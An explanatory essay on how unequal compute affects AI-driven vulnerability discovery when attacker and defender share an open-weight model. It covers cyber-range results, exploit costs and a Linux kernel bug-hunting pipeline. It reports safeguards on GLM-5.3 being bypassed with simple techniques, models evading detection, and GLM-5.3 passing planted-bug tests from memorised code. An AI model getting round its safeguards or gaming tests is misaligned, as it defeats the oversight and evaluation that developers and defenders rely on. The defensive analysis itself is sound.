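# Cyber offense and defense between rivals who share an AI model but not compute

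## What it means to share a model but not compute

Attackers and defenders in computer security both look for flaws in software, attackers to exploit them and defenders to fix them. By 2026, AI models could do much of this searching for either side. Some capable models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters (the weights) and run them on their own machines. An attacker and a defender can therefore use the same model, but they will rarely have the same amount of inference compute, which is the computing power spent running a trained model. One can measure it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or in dollars. Anyone protecting a system against a richer opponent needs to know how much having the same model helps when compute is unequal.

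### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. For example, a programmer might write a routine that opens image files and uses the image size listed in each file without checking it. Ordinary files list the correct size, so nobody notices the flaw. It goes out with the next release to every machine that installs the program, and may stay there for years. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026), an overview of AI hacking tests and their costs, mentions a Linux kernel bug that was 23 years old when someone found it with an AI coding tool and a short script.

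If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the software's makers do not yet know about it. The attacker still needs an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to attack (here, a malformed image), and a way to get it to a victim. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a hacker with a working browser exploit must still set up a website and get people to visit it.

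A defender who finds a bug first reports it to the program's maintainers, ideally with a reproducer, which is the code or steps that trigger the bug and so prove it exists. The maintainers triage the report by checking whether the bug is real, new and serious. Then they write a fix, often under an embargo, an agreed period in which everyone involved keeps the vulnerability secret. An embargo only helps against attackers who would have learned of the vulnerability from the report. An attacker who finds it independently can keep exploiting it during the embargo, and independent discovery is more likely when both sides search with the same model.

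Overlap is the share of one side's finds that the other side also makes. When overlap is high, the attacker is more likely to find a bug while it is still under embargo, but a bug the defender removes is also probably one the attacker would have had. The main danger to the defender comes from the residual bugs, those the attacker has found and the defender has not.

Publishing the fix helps attackers find the flaw, because anyone can read code changes in an open-source project. The vulnerability is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still open on every machine that lacks the fix. The time between the fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. The maintainers first have to ship the fix in an update, and then somebody has to install it, so the gap never closes on a machine that nobody updates. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working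 exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used an open-weight model to build working exploits from public Firefox fixes before the maintainers had shipped those fixes in an update.

A defender has to go through this cycle for every flaw in the attack surface, meaning all the code, services and accounts through which an attacker could get in. An attacker needs only one flaw they can exploit, or a few they can combine.

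### What running a model costs

Downloading open weights costs almost nothing, but running a large model takes a lot of hardware. The Beijing company Moonshot AI puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, holding the model takes about three terabytes of memory, many times what a single AI chip has. Smaller models need less hardware but lag behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. A defender who wants the large model now but lacks the chips to run it can rent it by the token from a company that hosts it.

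The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has published the cost of running several models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI let models read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run with this budget cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight.

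These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so real bills may differ. The figures are also surprisingly low. The Opus figure works out to 85 cents per million tokens, although the list price for input alone is $5. This is presumably because most of the tokens in a long run are text the model has already read, which hosts bill at a discount. None of these models finished the attack, so $46 is not the price of a successful break-in.

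Once both sides have the same weights, the richer side can turn its money into three things.

A rival with more compute can make each attempt longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes inference-time scaling, in which a model does better, especially on complex reasoning, when it can use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before its final answer. In AISI's tests of spring 2026, the strongest models were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, but weaker models were not. A bigger token budget is of little use once a model stalls, as GLM-5.2 did after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the range.

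It can also make more attempts. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a task that fails once may succeed on the next try. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

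1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, which is a generous assumption for the attacker because a defender may notice the early failures and change the network.

The side with more compute can also attack more targets. An attacker can run the same attack against a hundred organisations for about a hundred times the price of attacking one, without becoming more skilled.

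### The compute ratio

The compute ratio, r, is the attacker's spending on running the model divided by the defender's. If the defender spends $10,000 and the attacker spends $100,000, r = 10. At $46 per run of 100 million tokens, the defender can afford about 217 runs and the attacker about 2,170.

How much that tenfold difference matters depends on how hard the flaw is to find. If the model finds a flaw in a tenth of its runs, both sides will almost certainly have it within their first fifty, and the attacker's remaining two thousand runs are wasted on it. If a flaw turns up once in a thousand runs, the formula above gives the defender about a 20% chance of finding it and the attacker about 89%. Nobody knows these odds in advance for a real program, and runs of one model on one program are probably not independent.

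The value of r also depends on what one counts. An attacker who spreads $100,000 evenly over fifty organisations spends $2,000 on each, and against any single one of them r is only 0.2. But if all fifty use the same program, the attacker can spend the whole sum on that program and use the result against all of them. r also counts only spending on the model, and leaves out the engineers who do the triage and the weeks that may pass before anyone installs a finished fix.

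### Open weights and the balance of power

The question also bears on who should hold AI. People who favour open weights often defend them as a check on concentrated power. If only a few companies and governments held capable models, everyone else could use those models for defence only on terms the holders set. Open weights remove much of that dependence. AISI notes that users can host such models privately, send no data back to the developer, adapt them to their own tasks, and rely on a version that the developer cannot alter or withdraw. Lambert, whose newsletter follows open models closely, argues that they provide balance between attack and defence.

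AISI lists among the benefits of open models that they can be "run only at the cost of compute". If security outcomes follow compute even when the models are equal, then publishing the weights shifts the advantage from those who own the model to those who own the chips, and chip ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's import data, summarised by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asks for both responsible openness of models and fair access to compute.

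National shares of compute are only a rough guide to any particular contest. A hospital in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, and a criminal group does not control America's data centres. Anyone who defends open weights as an equaliser still needs a reason to think that a defender with the same model but less compute can hold out. There are two rival expectations about whether it can.

One view is that security depends on which side uses more compute. On this view, more searching keeps finding more flaws, so a defender has to search longer than any attacker will. The writer Drew Breunig compares this to proof of work, the scheme by which cryptocurrencies reward computation. AISI found that the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens, which fits this view, at least for attacks on networks. With r = 10, the defender fixes the shallow bugs, while the attacker finds those and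 deeper ones too. Having the same model then does little to protect the defender, because the attacker runs it for longer.

The other expectation is that a given program holds a limited stock of bugs, which a defender can exhaust. A defender who keeps searching will eventually find nearly everything the shared model can find, and after that the attacker's extra spending mostly turns up the same bugs. The outcome then depends on whether the defender's budget is large enough to reach that point, and not on r. The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have made a similar general argument, that growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Lambert seems to expect something similar, and describes the steep rise in reported vulnerabilities during 2026 as part of a curve that will take a long time to level off. However, a limited stock can still be very large,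 and programmers add to it with every release.

### How good the shared model was in late 2026

All this would matter little in practice if open-weight models were poor at hacking, but in mid-2026 they were middling. UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, the best of which finished the whole attack in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10. They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. This is the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

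GLM-5.3 narrowed that distance within weeks. Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, drew the most attention. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI independently rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

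Estimates of the remaining gap vary with the tests behind them:

| Who measured, and when in 2026 | Best open-weight model tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

For most of 2025 AISI had measured 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI bases its figure on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, Mythos Preview 165, and the best closed models of October 171. They add that some scores come from only a few tests.

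Such scores also need care because a model may remember the code it is tested on. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multistage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also tested whether the model could find bugs that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the changes, so it will probably do worse on a defender's private code that it has never seen.

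New open models will not always be better at hacking than earlier ones. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so such limits may also make a model less useful to defenders. A rich attacker also has more to spend than a poorer defender on training the ability back in.

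The premise of equal models may also fail because someone who can outspend a rival tenfold on running a public model may also be able to build, buy or steal a better private one. Defenders can have this advantage too, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) illustrates how much a better model can help. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. If the shared model cannot do a task at all, p in the formula above is zero, and a defender cannot succeed by paying for more runs.

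## Estimating what extra compute buys the attacker

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) is the best-known statement of the idea that security goes to whoever uses more compute. It appeared in April 2026, the day after AISI published its first test results for Mythos Preview. Breunig argued that cleverness earns defenders no advantage and that, to harden a system, they must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will.

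Breunig compared hacking to the way Bitcoin and similar currencies choose who adds the next entry to the ledger. Computers guess numbers until one guess produces an output that meets a set condition. Every guess has the same tiny chance, so ten times the computing power yields ten times as many winning guesses. His evidence that hacking works this way was a chart in which every model with a budget of 100 million tokens was still making progress. He expected software teams to add a stage after writing and reviewing code, in which a model searches for exploits until the money runs out.

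The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, replied that the analogy fails. He argued that enough guessing is certain to produce a winning number, but a model that keeps rereading the same code eventually runs out of new lines of thought. After that, the model's intelligence sets the limit. His example was a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that can be found only by seeing how several apparently harmless flaws combine. He said weak models sometimes report one of the flaws without understanding why it matters, while somewhat better models report nothing because they hallucinate less but still miss the combination. He based this on his own informal trials.

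Two sides with the same model face the same limit, so the attacker's advantage from extra compute depends on how many tokens it takes to reach that limit and whether the defender has enough compute to use that many.

### How success grows with the token budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tried to measure the return on extra tokens directly. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with far bigger budgets than testers usually allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, the steps in which a model acts and sees the result. No model could fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI added a compaction tool that let the models keep track of more of their history. Irregular did something similar.

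Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving at larger budgets. They made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved by 50 million. Earlier models had mostly wasted such budgets because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure.

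AISI also found a rough rule. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model succeeds at a rate S₀ with a budget of B₀ tokens, and each doubling adds k points, then with a budget of B tokens it succeeds at a rate of

S = S₀ + k · log₂(B / B₀)

An attacker who uses r times as many tokens per attempt as the defender is therefore ahead by k · log₂(r) points. This lead depends only on the ratio and grows slowly as the ratio rises.

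One can estimate k from AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. A ratio of r = 10 is 3.3 doublings, or about 18 points. On this curve, a defender using 5 million tokens per attempt succeeds 12% of the time, and an attacker using 50 million succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker with only twice the defender's tokens is about 5 points ahead.

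This is a much weaker return than the comparison with Bitcoin suggests, since in Bitcoin r = 10 would mean ten times as many wins. But 18 points is a lot when the defender starts from 12%.

The illustration does not measure any particular model, and the slope will differ between models and tasks. AISI warns that its samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history. Two sides with the same weights may well have different scaffolds, so they could spend the same amount and get different results. The rule must also stop holding at some point, because no success rate can exceed 100%. AISI mentions results from METR, a research non-profit, suggesting that gains at high budgets may not hold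 for all software engineering tasks.

### Longer attempts and repeated ones

An attacker with ten times the tokens can also make ten attempts of ordinary length. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts on The Last Ones in April. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time, if the attempts are independent. A single attempt ten times as long would succeed about 48% of the time, if the rule above held that far.

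Repeated short attempts also beat a single long one at smaller budgets. With 50 million tokens, the attacker in the illustration could make one attempt with a 30% chance of success, or ten attempts of 5 million tokens with a 12% chance each. The ten attempts would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because the 12% is an average over many tasks. Suppose that at 5 million tokens a model always solves 12 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 88. Its average is 12%, but ten attempts solve no more tasks than one. Real tasks presumably fall between this extreme and full independence between attempts. The 8% of AISI's tasks that were solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that some problems need a long attempt, and that many short ones are a poor substitute.

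The 30% success rate on The Last Ones is a better basis for this calculation because all ten runs faced the same network. But three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. At 11%, ten attempts would have only a 69% chance of at least one success.

A defender with less compute has to make the same choice. Someone with 500 million tokens could run 100 short searches of 5 million each, and would probably catch what the model finds easily. The same tokens would cover ten searches of 50 million, which have some chance at the problems that only long searches solve. A defender who runs only short searches, however many, leaves those problems to the attacker.

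### What one success costs

Irregular proposed cost per success, a measure that combines the length of attempts with their number. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and three succeed, each success costs about $33.

AISI and Irregular plotted this cost against the budget per attempt and found that it fell and then rose. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost of each success includes the cost of many failures. A bigger budget lets more runs finish. Past some point, though, the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

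The illustrative curve shows the same pattern. If every run used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at 2 million per run, about 37 million at 3 million per run, and 167 million at 50 million per run. The true figures would be lower because successful runs stop early. An attacker who does not care whom they rob therefore does better to keep runs short and move on when one fails. Only an attacker who wants a particular victim has a reason to use long runs, and a high r matters most against such an attacker.

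The costs in the study were small. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium tasks and most of the hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

Breunig's figures were far higher. He estimated that each attempt by Mythos Preview on The Last Ones cost $12,500, or about $42,000 per success at 3 successes in 10 attempts. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* points out that he priced all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million, although the input rate was $25. His estimate is therefore an upper limit. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6, whose runs cost AISI about $85 each, so a likelier figure is $425 per run, or about $1,400 per success. AISI has not published the actual cost.

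### The cyber ranges from April to December

AISI's ranges come closer to a real attack than its single tasks do, because a model has to chain many steps together. The results for models that finished a range in 2026 were:

| Reported in | Model | Range | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
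| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Until April no model had finished any of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI expected Mythos Preview's performance to keep improving beyond the 100-million-token limit. Soon afterwards, the news site The Decoder reported GPT-5.5's two successes and said that AISI had again seen no plateau.

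AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer checkpoint supplied by Anthropic (a later state of the same model from its training) doubled the score from 30% to 60%. The new checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a power plant in which the April version had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. At 5.4 points per doubling of compute, getting from 30% to 60% with compute alone would take nearly fifty times as much. This comparison is very rough, because it borrows a slope from other tests and rests on ten runs of each checkpoint. Still, a defender who shares a model with an attacker should check that both have the same version, since a better version can help more than a tenfold increase in compute.

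Kimi K3's single success in July matters most for a contest between equals, because anyone can run that model. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens per success. UK AISI and CAISI gave no price, but if K3 cost as much per token as GLM-5.2, a success would cost around $460. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a foothold inside.

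GLM-5.2's stall on The Last Ones looks like the kind of limit antirez describes. A poorer defender is better off if the shared model stalls early, provided the defender can reach the same point. AISI cannot tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. If the problem is planning, a better scaffold might get the model past the stall, and spending more on compute would then help again.

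AISI expected its Zero Energy cyber range to last much longer than it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate parts for office work, administration and research. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and the machines ran security software. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research part without being told how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

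GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Every completed run succeeded, so each model's median cost per run is also roughly its cost per success.

Extra attempts would have made little difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time, or for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did. Extra compute helps most when a model succeeds only some of the time, as K3 does on The Last Ones.

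The three OpenAI models are closed, and AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models on Zero Energy. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can do the same may be available to everyone by mid-2027. That date is extrapolated from a gap that has varied considerably.

### Falling prices at a fixed ratio

The price of a success on these ranges fell quickly, from about $1,400 on a weakly defended network in April (or $42,000 by Breunig's reckoning) to $168 on a much harder network in December. This drop may not be enough to make up for the poorer side's smaller supply of compute.

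When tokens cost half as much, both sides can buy twice as many, so the ratio r stays the same. On the illustrative curve, a defender who can afford 2 million tokens per attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and an attacker who can afford 20 million succeeds 23% of the time. After prices halve, they succeed about 10% and 28% of the time, so the attacker is still 18 points ahead.

Breunig argued that cheaper tokens would not end the race, because what attackers spend depends on what an exploit is worth to them. If breaking into a company is worth $50,000, an attacker can justify spending up to $50,000, whether that buys a billion tokens or ten billion. The defender then has to match that amount. Breunig allowed that this could change if models reached a point where more searching hardly improved security.

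On some tasks, success rates have already reached 100%. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. With the limit removed, GPT-5.5 always solved the sixth as well. An attacker with a thousand times the defender's budget can do no better on these tasks than the defender can. As prices fall, both sides can solve more tasks reliably, and the richer side's lead shrinks because it can't improve on a perfect success rate. The poorer defender benefits only if it runs the model first and fixes the vulnerabilities it finds, because the attacker can also count on succeeding.

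For easy work, the choice of model can also matter more than the compute ratio. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a factor of about 45. A defender who gives routine checks to the cheaper model can make up for r = 10 several times over, at least until the attacker switches too.

### From one target to many

An attacker who succeeds every time gains nothing from more attempts on the same network, so the remaining money is best spent on other networks. At $42,000 per success, $100,000 pays for two break-ins. At $1,400 it pays for about 70, and at $168 for nearly 600. Here the return on compute is proportional, as it is in Bitcoin, because doubling the spending doubles the number of victims.

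Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains why this would be new for many defenders. Most security planning has relied on what Irregular calls attacker scarcity. Skilled intruders are rare and have to choose their targets, so a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them even if its defences are poor. Once each attack gets cheap enough, such companies become worth attacking. The problem for large organisations is that attackers can try much more of their attack surface.

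But the attacker has spent only $168 on each of those 600 networks, and almost any company could spend that much to try the same attack on itself first. Many small firms have nobody to run the test or fix the problems it reveals, which may be a bigger obstacle for them than the price.

Extra compute can also make an attack faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, but its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who ran twelve copies at once, and stopped them all when the first succeeded, might expect to wait about five hours and pay $600 to $700. The poorer side, running one copy, would usually wait most of a day. The ten hours saved matter mainly if someone is trying to stop the intruder.

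### Networks with nobody watching

The Last Ones, one of AISI's tests, had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alarm. It was deliberately built with a route to the goal, and the attacker started inside the network. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy answers part of this objection because it had automatic protection and no planted route, but it had no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. Zorz lists other ways it was easier to attack than intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services,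 real users or forgotten systems. The lack of users and forgotten systems probably made it harder to attack, because many intruders get in through them. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

Defenders who respond would change the arithmetic above more than any of these details. The 97% for ten attempts assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing but tokens. Suppose instead that the defender notices each failure with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts, is

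p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p = 30% and d = 50%, the attacker's overall chance of success is 46%, nearly all of it from the first three attempts. At Kimi K3's rate of 10%, it is 18%, compared with 65% for ten unnoticed attempts. In this simple model, a rich attacker runs out of chances long before running out of money, so r hardly matters. A watchful defender would presumably also interrupt some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, since a 15-hour intrusion leaves a lot of time to notice it. The ranges give no estimate of d, and contests against live defenders are separate evidence.

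Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and in simulated network attacks from 94% to 100%. Success in evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result on a network that AISI calls hardened. The two organisations tested different systems and may well define "hardened" differently.

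The objection is weaker for the part of an attack that the defender can't see. An attacker with a copy of the defender's software can search it for flaws on private machines and fail thousands of times without setting off an alarm. Tests run without a defender are a fair guide to this stage, and the attacker can use all of its extra compute before the defender has anything to notice.

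## Searching the defender's own software

A defender can search its own software as privately as an attacker can, and can start sooner because it has new code before anyone else. Usually, AI agents that use little compute first read a lot of code and mark what looks suspicious. Stronger agents then study those places, and test programs show which of the suspected bugs are real.

OpenAI ran such a search in mid-October 2026 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 vulnerabilities of one serious kind, found at a cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the model as an unreleased security model, while OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber.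 The weights are closed on either account, so a defender with an open-weight model can follow the same steps but cannot repeat the run exactly.

### Choosing the code and finding candidates

The defender first decides which code to read. The best code to start with handles data from outsiders, as image decoders, login pages and network services do, or runs with high privileges. In OpenAI's run, AI "scout" agents went through millions of lines to pick targets (Leong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*). They chose 5,034 areas averaging about 560 lines each, for a total of about 2.8 million lines, or roughly 7% of the kernel.

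At the same price per line, covering the whole kernel would have cost about $17 million. The remaining 93% presumably has fewer bugs per line, since the scouts tried to pick the most promising areas, but it probably has some. Later steps can't find bugs in code the scouts passed over, and an attacker with ten times the compute can read much more of that code.

The two mistakes a scout can make have very different costs. A false alarm wastes one analysis, while a miss leaves the bug in place. If an area has a probability q of containing a bug, finding a bug is worth V dollars, and analysing the area costs c dollars, the defender should analyse it whenever

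q · V > c

If analysing an area of code costs $10 and finding a bug is worth $1,000, the defender should analyse any area with more than a 1% chance of containing a bug. Scouts should therefore mark far more code for analysis than they believe to be faulty.

Stronger "analyst" agents then read the marked areas and write down what they think is wrong. OpenAI's analysts produced 2,308 candidate flaws in 12 hours, a little under one for every two areas. Here the defender has to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones, with the trade-offs described earlier. Analysts miss a flaw when it depends on code outside the area they are reading, or when they find one bug and stop looking for a second. Another attempt with the same instructions may repeat the same oversight, so it helps to vary what the agents look for, such as memory errors in one attempt and missing permission checks in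 the next.

### Reproducing and ranking the bugs

A bug candidate reported by a model is unconfirmed until something triggers the bug. OpenAI's system wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines, simulated computers that keep any damage away from real ones. Tools inside these machines detected memory errors. Antipov (2026) reports in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* that the system reproduced 1,724 of the 2,308 candidates (74.7%) in 30 hours.

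It lacked the time or the right conditions to reproduce the other 584, so some of them are probably real. A kernel bug may appear only on particular hardware, for example, or only when two events coincide. A defender who discards every candidate that fails to reproduce will lose some real bugs, and an attacker with more compute can keep trying them. It is better to keep a list of the failures and retry them when compute is cheap. Memory-error detectors also miss bugs that involve no memory error, such as a program's failure to check whether a user may read a file. Finding these bugs takes a different test, such as one that logs in as an ordinary user and tries to open the file.

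A project that receives 1,724 bug reports at once cannot treat them all as urgent, so the bugs must then be ranked. OpenAI ranked them by trying to exploit them. Its agents built 1,169 working exploits for local privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access to a machine gains full control of it (root access). Many of these exploits used the same bugs, and removing the duplicates left 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The agents also built 291 demonstrations that leak information. An attacker needs an account or a foothold on the machine first, so these results do not mean that a stranger can break into any Linux server over the internet.

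The machines in these tests ran an ordinary Linux distribution with its standard protections switched on. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits worked in kernelCTF, a Google competition that uses a hardened system which exposes less of the kernel. A company that runs such a system might fix those 21 first, while one with ordinary Linux desktops has 948 to deal with. Still, 21 is a lot from one search, since competitors had produced only 26 successful privilege-escalation exploits in all of 2026.

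Ranking bugs by exploit can mislead when an attack succeeds through a bug other than the one the agent was assigned to test. The assigned bug then looks more dangerous than it is, and the bug actually used may go unrecorded. In one early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks had gained root this way, and OpenAI tightened its procedure after noticing. A simple check is to fix only the assigned bug and rerun the exploit, which should fail if it relied on that bug.

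A bug that the agents fail to exploit may still be dangerous. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) says that OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques unknown to the outside experts it consulted. It would have been wrong to rank those bugs as harmless because no known technique could exploit them.

The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's list prices for developers, which comes to $241 per area, $704 per reproduced bug and $1,280 per distinct privilege-escalation bug. Building a successful exploit cost $359 on average, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026). If that average covers all 1,169 exploits, they cost about $420,000, or about a third of the total. A defender who plans to fix every reproduced bug can save most of that $420,000, but one with too few engineers needs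 the exploits to rank which bugs to fix first.

For an attacker, $1,280 is cheap. OpenNET compares it with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar exploit at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN. Even one such exploit would justify spending much more than $1,280 to find it, though nobody would pay prizes that large for 948 of them.

### What the better model bought

OpenAI had made a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network.

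| | July | October | October ÷ July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 | 2.4 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation bugs | 166 | 948 | 5.7 |
| Cost per bug | about $3,090 | about $1,280 | 0.41 |

October's run had both a newer model and more money. On the generous assumption that the number of bugs found grows in proportion to spending, GPT-5.6 Sol would have found about 392 with October's budget. The extra money would then account for at most 226 of the additional bugs, and the other 556 would have other causes. If each further dollar finds fewer bugs than the one before, the extra money accounts for even fewer.

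The model probably accounts for most of the 556, but maybe not all of it. OpenAI may have improved the scaffold between the two runs or searched different parts of the kernel, and the price of a token may have changed. However, as Radar Digital points out, the kernel had received three more months of fixes by October, which should have made bugs harder to find.

Three months of progress in models helped more than a 2.4-fold increase in spending, so a defender whose model is three months behind the attacker's would have to spend more than 2.4 times as much as the attacker to keep up, and possibly far more. When both sides download the new model on the same day, neither gains this advantage, and the difference in compute matters again.

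### The exponential cost of new bugs

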